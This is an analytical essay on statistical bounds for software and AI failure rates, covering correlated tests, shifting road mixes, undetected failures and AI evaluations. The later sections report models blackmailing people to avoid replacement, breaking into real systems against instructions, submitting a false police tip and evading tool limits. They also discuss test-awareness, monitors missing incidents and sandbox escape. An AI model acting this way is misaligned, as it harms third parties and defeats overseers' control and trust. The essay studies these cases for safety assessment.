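Salako and Muhammad remove this advantage by having the assessor calculate the result for every possible division of the errors into false alarms and misses, and use the lowest. Two errors of unknown type, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. This is safe, but the result is always zero if the assessor has a floor only on the total. In practice, the assessor needs evidence for a floor on each type of error, and probably better logs.

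Few engineers would believe that a monitor could never raise a false alarm. An assessor who rejects that possibility can express this by setting a lower bound above zero on the false-alarm rate.

### Wrong labels, repeated frames and accidents

These results assume that the log's labels are correct. One of Salako and Muhammad's illustrative logs contains 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. If reviewers mislabelled one decision in 10,000, the log would contain about five wrong labels, more than the four classifier errors it records. The problem is worst for interventions, because their labels depend on simulating what would have happened without the intervention.

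The results also treat each decision as an independent trial, although a camera produces many nearly identical frames of the same scene, and a classifier that fails on one frame will often fail on the next. This dependence matters when estimating accident rates from error rates, because a single wrong frame is usually harmless. In a system described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. A detector that misses one frame in a hundred independently would almost never miss 14 in a row, but a detector with the same average could cause crashes if its misses came in long runs.

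*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through this step for an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. To meet this limit, Pai requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 10% of images.

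If the misses were independent, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. If instead the network always detected nine signs in ten and never detected the tenth, it would still miss 10% of images, but the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that successive images are correlated and uses independence only to set the requirements. Testers then have to verify those requirements, including the limit for whole taxi operations, on realistic sequences of images. By the rule of three, showing that limit with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign. The pilot is also watching for the sign and the failure is classed as minor, so the limit is far looser than the one for a catastrophic failure, which makes a test of this size feasible.

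## What happens when the statistical assumptions are wrong

The rule of three and the usual forms of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) assume that trials are independent, that they match the conditions of future use, and that someone notices every failure. Correlated camera frames violate the first assumption. CBI uses the least favourable prior, but it still relies on all three assumptions.

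### Tests that depend on one another

Failures often come in runs. A control program's inputs change gradually, so once they enter a region where the program fails, they may stay there for some time. A failure can also corrupt the program's memory and cause the next one.

Klotz's 1973 model lets each test outcome depend on the one before. Its two parameters are x, the probability of failure on demand (pfd), and λ, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The tests are independent if λ equals x, but if λ is higher, failures cluster and so do successes.

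The overall chance of failure must stay at x on every test. If q is the chance of a failure straight after a success, then

x = xλ + (1 − x)q, so q = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x).

A clean record of n tests needs one initial success and then n − 1 more without a failure. Its probability is

(1 − x) × (1 − q)^(n−1), which for small x is usually close to e^(−(1−λ)nx).

This is the formula for independent tests with (1 − λ)n in place of n. If λ is 0.9, ten tests give about as much evidence as one independent test, and the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 30/n. The table shows the effect on 3,000 tests without a failure.

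| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance that a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ passes | 95% upper bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the pfd (independent) | 5% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.95 |

In the last row, the first test determines all the others, so 3,000 tests provide no more evidence than one. Negative dependence, in which a failure on one test makes failure on the next less likely, has very little effect. For a pfd of 10⁻³, it can lower λ from 0.001 to 0 at most, which changes the bound by about 0.1%.

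### A small doubt about independence

An assessor rarely knows λ, but may suspect that the tests are not quite independent. Salako and Zhao consider three assessors with different complete priors for the pfd. Each gives a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence. As failure-free tests accumulate, each assessor's guaranteed confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that, under such priors, this eventual fall occurs if the assessor gives positive dependence any probability above zero.

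*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the analysis to assessors who can state only a few beliefs. The table shows results from the paper's formula for an assessor who is 75% confident that an engineering target has been met and wants to claim a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. The target is a pfd of 10⁻⁵ in the first two columns of results and zero in the last.

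| Clean tests | Certain of independence | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, target of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% | 98.7% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

The worst-case prior assigns the 1% doubt to a system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ and a λ of 1. Such a system has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, while a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500,000. The clean record is therefore about 150 times more likely with the inadequate system, which outweighs the assessor's initial preference for the good one. A fault-free system also passes every test, so the confidence in the last column levels off instead of falling.

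A very small doubt about whether tests are independent can prevent an assessor from reaching high confidence. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system that may have a pfd of 10⁻⁵ passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the pfd is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor gives a 0.35% probability to positive dependence, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. For 99% confidence, the odds in favour of the claim must be at least 99 to 1, but testing does not reduce the weight of the dependent case.

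Taken literally, a λ of 1 means that a system that passes its first test will pass all the later ones too. The pfd is high only because it also covers fresh starts on which the system would fail from the beginning. An operator who keeps one system running in unchanged conditions therefore faces less risk than the table suggests. Salako and Zhao give more practical explanations for a long clean run on a poor system, such as tests that are too easy or a test oracle that misses failures, neither of which would protect the system in service.

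A few failures can help, because a perfectly correlated system would either pass every test or fail every test, and a mixed record rules that out. In the autonomous vehicle example, confidence can eventually approach certainty after some failures but not after a clean record. This takes far more driving, however, especially if two failures come in a row. If the assessor's belief in positive dependence is at least as strong as the belief that the vehicle meets its target, a few isolated failures permanently reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero.

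### One accident rate for different roads

A car may be much more likely to have an accident on a crowded street in the rain than on an empty motorway. This variation is a problem for a single probability of failure per mile (pfm) only when the mix of conditions changes. If difficult conditions always make up a tenth of the miles, the pfm is the average over the mix, and accident-free miles drawn from that mix bound it as usual.

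Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that the mix of road conditions is unlikely to be stable early in a fleet's deployment. His model has a separate probability of failure per mile (pfm) for each kind of road condition, and every mile driven updates the beliefs about these probabilities and about how often the car meets each condition.

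Suppose there are only two kinds of road, easy and hard. The assessor's belief about accident rates is equivalent to having seen 2 accidents in 2,000 miles on easy roads and 2 in 200 miles on hard roads. The assessor's belief about the mix of roads is equivalent to having seen 100 earlier miles, 10 of them hard. The car then drives 50 easy miles and 50 hard miles without an accident.

| | Before | After 100 clean miles |
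|---|---|---|
| Average pfm on easy roads | 2/2,000 = 0.0010 | 2/2,050 = 0.00098 |
| Average pfm on hard roads | 2/200 = 0.010 | 2/250 = 0.008 |
| Expected share of hard miles | 10/100 = 10% | 60/200 = 30% |
| Forecast pfm | 0.0019 | 0.0031 |

The assessor now considers the car more reliable on both kinds of road, but the forecast is about 60% worse because the assessor also expects a larger share of the miles to be on hard roads. If the assessor had kept that share at 10%, the forecast would have improved to 0.0017.

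Popov's example has five road conditions and five cars, which together drive 500 miles without an accident. The expected share of the worst condition rises from 10% to about 23%. By his figures, the average pfm rises from 0.0023 to 0.0025, whereas it would have fallen to 0.0020 with the original mix of conditions. The average rises only because the calculation treats the test miles as a sample of future driving. That is reasonable for cars already carrying passengers wherever they want to go, but not if engineers deliberately looked for difficult roads, because the log then reflects their test plan.

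Popov also compares his model with CBI. The table shows confidence in two claims after the 500 clean miles, with a corrected CBI result in the last column.

| Claim | Before driving | Popov's model | Single pfm, complete prior | CBI as published | CBI corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfm at most 0.002 | 41% | 36% | 56% | 54% | 41% |
| Pfm at most 0.003 | 82% | 76% | 91% | 93% | 82% |

The published conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) figures cannot be right. A CBI result cannot exceed the result for any single prior that fits the stated belief, but the published 93% exceeds the 91% obtained from one such prior. The error seems to arise because Popov starts with 82% confidence that the pfm is at most 0.003, but places all of that probability at 0.001. If that belief is the only constraint and the 82% is placed at 0.003 instead, a failure-free record cannot raise the guaranteed confidence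 above 82%.

The main criticism still applies after the correction, because CBI's confidence of 82% is still higher than the 76% under Popov's model. CBI's search covered only the priors for a single pfm. After two accidents, however, CBI's confidence in a pfm of at most 0.002 drops to 0.003%, below the 34% under Popov's model, because the stated beliefs allow a very low pfm.

Popov calls the examples contrived, and their accident rates of about one in 400 miles are far above the human death rate. The effect could be stronger at realistic rates, because a few thousand miles of driving provide a good deal of evidence about the mix of roads but almost none about the death rate. His model also assumes that safe driving in one condition is no evidence of safety in any other. Using a single pfm implies the opposite, that a mile without a failure is equally good evidence of safety in every condition.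 The truth is probably somewhere in between, and Popov acknowledges that his assumption may be hard to justify.

Popov (2025) points out in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* that a fleet may satisfy its safety claim on average while some of its cars violate it. With the initial beliefs in the two-road example, a car that drives 80% of its miles on hard roads has a forecast pfm of 0.0082, more than four times the fleet's. He proposes that each car record its own mix of conditions but use the whole fleet's accident data for each condition. He could not try this on real data because the American, British and German accident databases he examined lacked the necessary detail.

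### Inputs that the test left out

A new operational profile can raise or lower a program's pfd without any change to the code. Two simple limits show how much worse it can get:

- If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the pfd can grow by a factor of at most k. The 95% bound becomes 3k/n.
- If a share w of the inputs in use are of a kind that the test never included, the program might fail on all of them. The bound becomes about 3/n + w.

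Ladkin gives an example of the second problem. Some critical software has a debug or maintenance mode that shows internal data to its maintainers. In this mode, the software routinely fails to perform its critical function. A particular combination of input values, which the customer may not know, switches the mode on. The supplier's operating records usually contain no examples of this combination, but it may occur occasionally in the customer's ordinary use.

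Suppose the records cover 3 million demands without a failure, which supports a pfd of 10⁻⁶. The new application's profile is identical to the old one "in all but one point", as Ladkin puts it, but if one demand in 10,000 switches on the maintenance mode, the pfd is at least 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. This holds even if the software recovers immediately after each such demand. More records from the old application would not help, because they would never include such a demand.

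A belief that the software is fault-free gives no protection here either, because the combination is a new kind of demand.

The missing condition may not look like an input. Ladkin describes software whose developers assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. They had deliberately avoided any such dependence, and the software did not need to know its location. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working properly. A long service record from places with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence.

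Testers can make their results less sensitive to changes in the operational profile by deliberately exercising the different branches of the code evenly. Bishop (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, says that a radically different profile can massively increase the failure rate, but that the estimated rate may change little between profiles if the code is tested this way. This depends on the assumptions of Bishop's model. Tests spread evenly over the code also no longer follow any one user's profile, so the 3/n bound does not apply directly to that user.

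### Failures that nobody notices

Ladkin states that the statistics require testers to detect and record every failure, including any that another failure masks. If they miss some, the reliability claim is too optimistic, and the size of the error is easy to derive.

Suppose that the detector catches a fraction d of failures and that the true failure probability is p:

1. On each trial, the chance of a recorded failure is d × p.
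2. The chance of an empty failure log after n independent trials is (1 − dp)^n, or about e^(−dnp).
3. Setting this to 0.05 gives dnp = 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is 3/(dn).

| Share of failures detected (d) | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a pfd below 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3/n | 3,000 |
| 90% | 3.3/n | 3,300 |
| 50% | 6/n | 6,000 |
| 10% | 30/n | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300/n | 300,000 |

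Police reports miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes in the United States. If an analyst relied on them alone and found no injury crashes in n miles, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would be about 4.4/n, compared with 3/n if every crash were reported. The basic CBI theorem needs the same correction for missed failures. If the detector catches half the failures, the 0.83 billion trials in the theorem's worked example become about 1.7 billion.

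A moderate loss of detection therefore has a limited effect on the bound, provided the assessor knows the detection probability d. If the assessor doesn't know d but can defend a minimum value for it, the safe course is to use that minimum. If the assessor can't defend a minimum above zero, the log supports no bound, because a detector that catches nothing produces an empty log however unreliable the system is.

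Testers can estimate d by planting known failures. If the detector catches all 300 planted failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of failures like them. Combining this with a 95% bound on the rate of recorded failures gives at least 90% confidence that p is below about 3.03/n. However, real failures may be harder to recognise than planted ones. Developers also tend to remove the failures they can see, so those that remain may be mostly the kind the detector misses.

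Uncertainty about d, like doubt about independence, can make confidence fall as trials without a recorded failure accumulate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and gives the remaining 10% to a pfd of 10⁻³. Independently, there is a 5% chance that the failure detector misses every failure and a 95% chance that it catches every one. After 5,000 trials with no recorded failures, the assessor is 99% sure that the pfd is 10⁻⁴. After 100,000, this drops back to 90%, because even the better system would almost certainly have failed by then. The detector is therefore probably broken, in which case the log provides no evidence about the pfd.

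### Widening the model

CBI is conservative only about the prior. If the statistical model leaves out λ, the mix of roads or d, the worst-case search does not cover unfavourable values of them.

Salako and Zhao adopt a remedy that the statistician Draper proposed in 1995, in which an assessor who doubts an assumption replaces the model with a broader one that contains the original as a special case. Salako and Zhao also search the broader model for the worst case, so the result is conservative about the new parameter as well. An assessor could do the same for Popov's example. A search over multi-condition priors that included his could guarantee no more than 36% confidence in a pfm of 0.002.

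A broader model requires the assessor to justify more beliefs, and it still has assumptions of its own. In the Klotz model, each outcome depends only on the one before it, and the strength of that dependence never changes. The model cannot represent a software update. It also uses one parameter for both runs of failures and runs of successes, although an assessor may have good evidence against one and not the other. Salako and Zhao suggest widening the model again if doubts persist, but some assumptions will always remain.

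Engineers can sometimes make an assumption true instead of modelling what happens when it is false. They can reset a protection system between demands, lock out its maintenance mode while it is in service, record the conditions of each test, and plant failures to check that the detector catches them. The assessor then only needs to allow for the chance that these measures did not work, though even a 1% chance can matter when the claim requires 99% confidence.

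## What the results mean for claims about AI failure rates

Each new conversation with a language model, a program that generates text in response to text, starts from the same stored model with nothing carried over, unless developers have added a memory feature. In this respect the Bernoulli model fits a chatbot better than it fits most conventional software. Its other assumptions, that the tests resemble real use and that somebody notices the failures, are harder to satisfy.

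If a developer runs 1,000 test scenarios and the model does nothing harmful in any of them, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. The result is therefore compatible with up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses.

### How many trials a clean score contains

In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude models in a simulated office where they learned that someone planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios. According to The Jerusalem Post, models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have not blackmailed anyone in these tests.

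The upper bound that such a score puts on a model's failure rate depends on how different the scenarios are. Anthropic did not trust Haiku 4.5's results on a similar suite, partly because the suite consisted of many variants of only three core scenarios. If a model always treats variants of one scenario alike, a thousand variants of three scenarios amount to three trials, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 63% instead of 0.3%. The right figure is probably in between, but finding it requires an estimate of how strongly results on the variants are correlated.

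A bound on the rate of blackmail also applies only to blackmail. Anthropic later built simulations in which agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act for them.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Larger samples exist. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of evaluations, training and other work, and found four incidents involving seven runs. The testers had told each model to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target and had said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

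With four incidents in 481 million transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 9.15/481 million, or about two per 100 million transcripts. The bound is this low partly because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. The rate is far higher among runs that did.

| Trials counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts | 7 | 1.5 per 100 million |
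| 141,000 security-test transcripts in which Anthropic first thought internet access was possible | 6 | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| Later simulations of a misconfigured test, Claude Mythos 5 | | About 80% |
| The same simulations, two newer models | | About 30% |

The failure rates in the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of more than ten million because they describe different operational profiles. The top row's rate is weak evidence of how often the model will fail when a customer gives it a security task, an open connection and no legitimate way to finish.

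The count also depends on how many incidents the search catches. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. The wider search found all four incidents again, but finding four out of four establishes, at 95% confidence, only that it catches at least 47% of such incidents. Allowing for missed incidents could by itself double the bound, and incidents the searchers already know about are probably easier to find than new ones.

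A failure can also go unnoticed in a log for months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Until then, a count of known false tips would have been zero. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, because their system had marked it as spam.

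The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic reported in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. An analyst needs the number of comparable tasks to turn such cases into a failure rate. One false tip in 10,000 tasks gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 2,100, while one false tip in ten million tasks gives about 1 in 2.1 million.

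### Running three billion trials

Testing flight control software on billions of inputs takes years, unless testers can speed up the software. A developer can query thousands of copies of a language model at once, so three billion trials are conceivable. The table gives rough costs under assumed prices.

| Work | Assumption | Total for three billion |
|---|---|---|
| Short queries | 1 cent each | $30 million |
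| Agent tasks | $5 each | $15 billion |
| Human review of each result | One minute each, 2,000 working hours a year | 25,000 person-years |

A large developer could run the short queries, but long agent tasks would take much longer. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Three billion ten-hour runs would take 3.4 million years on one copy of the model, or 3.4 years on a million copies.

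Human review costs far more than the short queries, so developers use other models as judges. In Anthropic's search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude then reviewed those. The same share of three billion would be 57 million.

The judge's misses weaken the bound as the detection formula describes, and a judge can share the weaknesses of the model it is judging. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's written reasoning, missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor judged that no real harm was occurring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment, also mentions a gap in a safety classifier for chemical and biological risks that went unnoticed for eleven months. The lack of alarms in that period was not evidence about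 anything that fell into the gap.

Even a perfect judge can't make the test resemble real use. Past conversations are the best available sample, but customers keep finding new uses, and an agent with access to email or a bank account can do harm that a chatbot could not.

The model also changes. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, and the company had newer ones to test by the time it published its analysis. If a developer replaces a model every three months, a test that takes 3.4 years is out of date before it ends. Even a short test supports a bound on the failure rate of only the version tested, unless the assessor can justify applying the evidence to other versions.

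### Per query, per task or per year

A failure rate for an AI model means little without its unit. Suppose a model causes serious harm in one query in a billion, and an agent makes 100 queries to complete a task.

| Exposure | Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| One task | 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| One company for a year, at 10,000 tasks a day | 365 million | 0.37 | 31% |
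| A service handling a billion queries a day, for a year | 365 billion | 365 | Practically 100% |

At a rate of one failure per billion queries, the largest service in the table would average one failure a day. That average holds even if failures cluster, but clustering lowers the chance of at least one failure, because several failures may come from the same bad task.

Published figures need the same conversion. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card (the report published with a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates per completion, or model response. Anthropic's monitoring found clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002% of completions and attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01%. If a long task takes 200 completions, these rates imply dishonesty in up to 0.04% of tasks and attempts to get around restrictions in up to 2%. A company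 running 10,000 such tasks a day could see up to four with dishonesty and 200 with attempts to get around restrictions.

The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. If it detected at least one dishonest completion, a dishonesty rate below 0.0002% implies a sample of more than 500,000 completions. Finding no malicious actions in 500,000 completions would support a 95% upper bound of 0.0006%, or six in a million, on their rate, provided the monitor would have detected them. A larger sample would lower that bound.

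A claim about a whole deployment can be surprisingly demanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. Their example claims that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000 over three months. If the agent does 1,000 tasks a day, that is 91,000 tasks, so the permitted rate is

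10⁻⁴ / 91,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per task.

Demonstrating this level of reliability by testing, at 95% confidence, takes about 2.7 billion tasks without a failure. That is equivalent to 30,000 three-month deployments without a failure, or 7,500 years of operation at one company. Barrett and colleagues recognise that moving from everyday reliability to aviation's level requires a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

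### A catastrophe that could happen only once

Some claims are about events that nobody could observe more than once, such as humanity permanently losing control of AI. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without this happening. From that record, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/4, or 0.75, catastrophes a year, which is no reassurance. Lowering the bound to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

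Counting queries instead of years seems to help. A billion queries a day for four years is 1.46 trillion, which gives an upper bound of about two catastrophes per trillion queries. But a year contains 365 billion of those queries, and multiplying the two gives

(3 / 1.46 trillion) × 365 billion = 0.75 a year.

Changing the unit adds no evidence. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although most of those queries went to models too weak to cause such a catastrophe. And if the catastrophe left no survivors, anyone able to read the record would find no catastrophe in it, whatever the rate.

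An analyst can count less serious events and estimate how often they would lead to a catastrophe:

rate of catastrophe = rate of dangerous actions × chance that one leads to catastrophe.

Testers can estimate the rate of dangerous actions, as Anthropic did in its simulations. The chance that a dangerous action escalates is harder to estimate. Human driving has produced an enormous record of how many injury crashes are fatal, but no equivalent record exists for AI, so the estimate has to come from an argument about the model's abilities and the safeguards around it.

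### Models that recognise tests

The bound from a clean test applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Haiku 4.5 often said during evaluations that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it was also aware of this at times when it didn't say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its argument that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

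Suppose a model recognises 99% of test scenarios as tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 1,000 scenarios, only about ten of them are evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is about 26% instead of 0.3%. If the model recognises every test, the results put no upper bound on that rate, however many scenarios the developer adds.

Awareness of testing can also make the measured failure rate too high. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might be more careful on real systems. But Mythos 5 had also stated that its environment was a simulation while it was attacking real systems. In later experiments, it continued when researchers made the evidence that the environment was real clearer, and stopped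 only when that evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic at first accepted the models' stated beliefs as the explanation for the incidents. After more analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. Testers therefore can't correct a failure rate just by removing the runs in which the model wrote that nothing was real.

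### Users who look for failures

Attackers look for the rare failures that ordinary users meet by accident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

Suppose one wording defeats a model's safeguards and would turn up by chance in one query in a trillion. Three billion random tests would almost certainly miss it. If one user finds it and others copy it, so that it appears in 1,000 of a million queries, the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a billion times the original rate. When users choose their inputs deliberately, there is no useful limit on how far a change in the operational profile can raise the failure rate.

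Attackers can also retry. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a script that makes 5,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

For this kind of use, an attack campaign is a better unit than a query. If 20 independent teams of comparable skill each spend a month trying to defeat the safeguards and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the next such team's chance of success is about 14%. This bound is much weaker than a per-query figure, but it describes the threat more accurately. It no longer applies if attackers have better tools or more time than the testers had.

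### What could justify a strong prior

If testing alone can't establish the failure rate, the assessor needs prior evidence. No one can credibly claim that a language model is free of faults in general, so the prior has to concern one serious kind of failure. Suppose an assessor could defend 90% confidence that a model causes such a failure at most once in ten million queries. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) would then require 830,000 queries without such a failure to give 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, instead of the three million needed with testing alone.

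Anthropic's August report claims that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour without the company knowing. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The company bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour. It rates each line of evidence separately, using "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

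The combined strength of the four lines of evidence depends on whether they share a weakness. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability of hidden misalignment, and each line of evidence alone would reduce it to 20%. If all four are independent, together they reduce it to 0.4%. But the probability could stay at 20% if all four depend on one assumption, such as that researchers would recognise severe misalignment when they saw it.

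Each source of evidence has its own difficulties:

- **Earlier models.** A good record is relevant if the new model is similar. But Mythos 5 did much worse than other Claude models on measures of recklessness and biased reasoning, and Anthropic's tests before release did not warn of misalignment that severe.
- **Training.** Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February cites the difficulty of producing coherently misaligned models on purpose, which is some evidence that they rarely arise by accident. When Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training, however, it found no single cause. It did find that adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced the problem.
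- **Interpretability.** Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. In the Mythos 5 case, this suggested only weakly that the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state. A result like that can prompt an investigation but can't justify 90% confidence in a very low failure rate.
- **Proof of limited properties.** Engineers may be able to prove that an agent's software environment gives it no way to delete a file or reach the internet. This covers the surroundings rather than the model.

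Containment seems the most promising of these, because Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a simple backup applies to it. If a model tries to leave its test environment in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and there is a 1% chance that the environment has a gap, the probability that the model escapes in a given run is at most 1 in 100,000.

The 1% has to include mistakes in setting up the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary in evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The argument also requires any gap to exist before the model starts work. An agent that can edit the containment software could create one, and Barrett and colleagues identify attacks on safety infrastructure as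 a possible route to harm.

Another basis for confidence is that a model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August report on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

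This sort of prior does not carry over to a more capable model. An aircraft part's good record is usually some evidence that its successor will be reliable, but if a model was harmless because it was weak, its record is almost no evidence that a more capable successor will be harmless.

### Words or numbers

Anthropic gives its overall risk ratings in words. Between February and August 2026, its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell whether this means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or what evidence would have justified keeping the old rating.

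Reviewers can still challenge a verbal rating. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research and development. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but it thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These disagreements are about the quality of the evidence, and without a numerical target nobody can calculate how much evidence is missing.

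The argument for using numbers comes from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the safety case to British nuclear regulation in 1965 and notes that engineers in those industries maintain one from the start of development until they retire the system. A number lets critics check the evidence against the claim. If the fictional robotics company claims a risk of less than 1 in 10,000 over three months, anyone can work out that demonstrating this by testing alone would take billions of tasks, and ask what other evidence supports the claim.

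Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for claims of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months, and wants companies to publish their evidence before others try to audit their conclusions.

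Cotra's objection is strongest for catastrophes, where a precise figure would mostly reflect somebody's judgement, and weaker for failures that testers can count. For example, a developer could claim that one version of an agent submits an unauthorised form in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks on public websites. Supporting this claim at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tasks drawn from real use in which reviewers find no unauthorised submissions, or 600,000 if reviewers catch only half of them.
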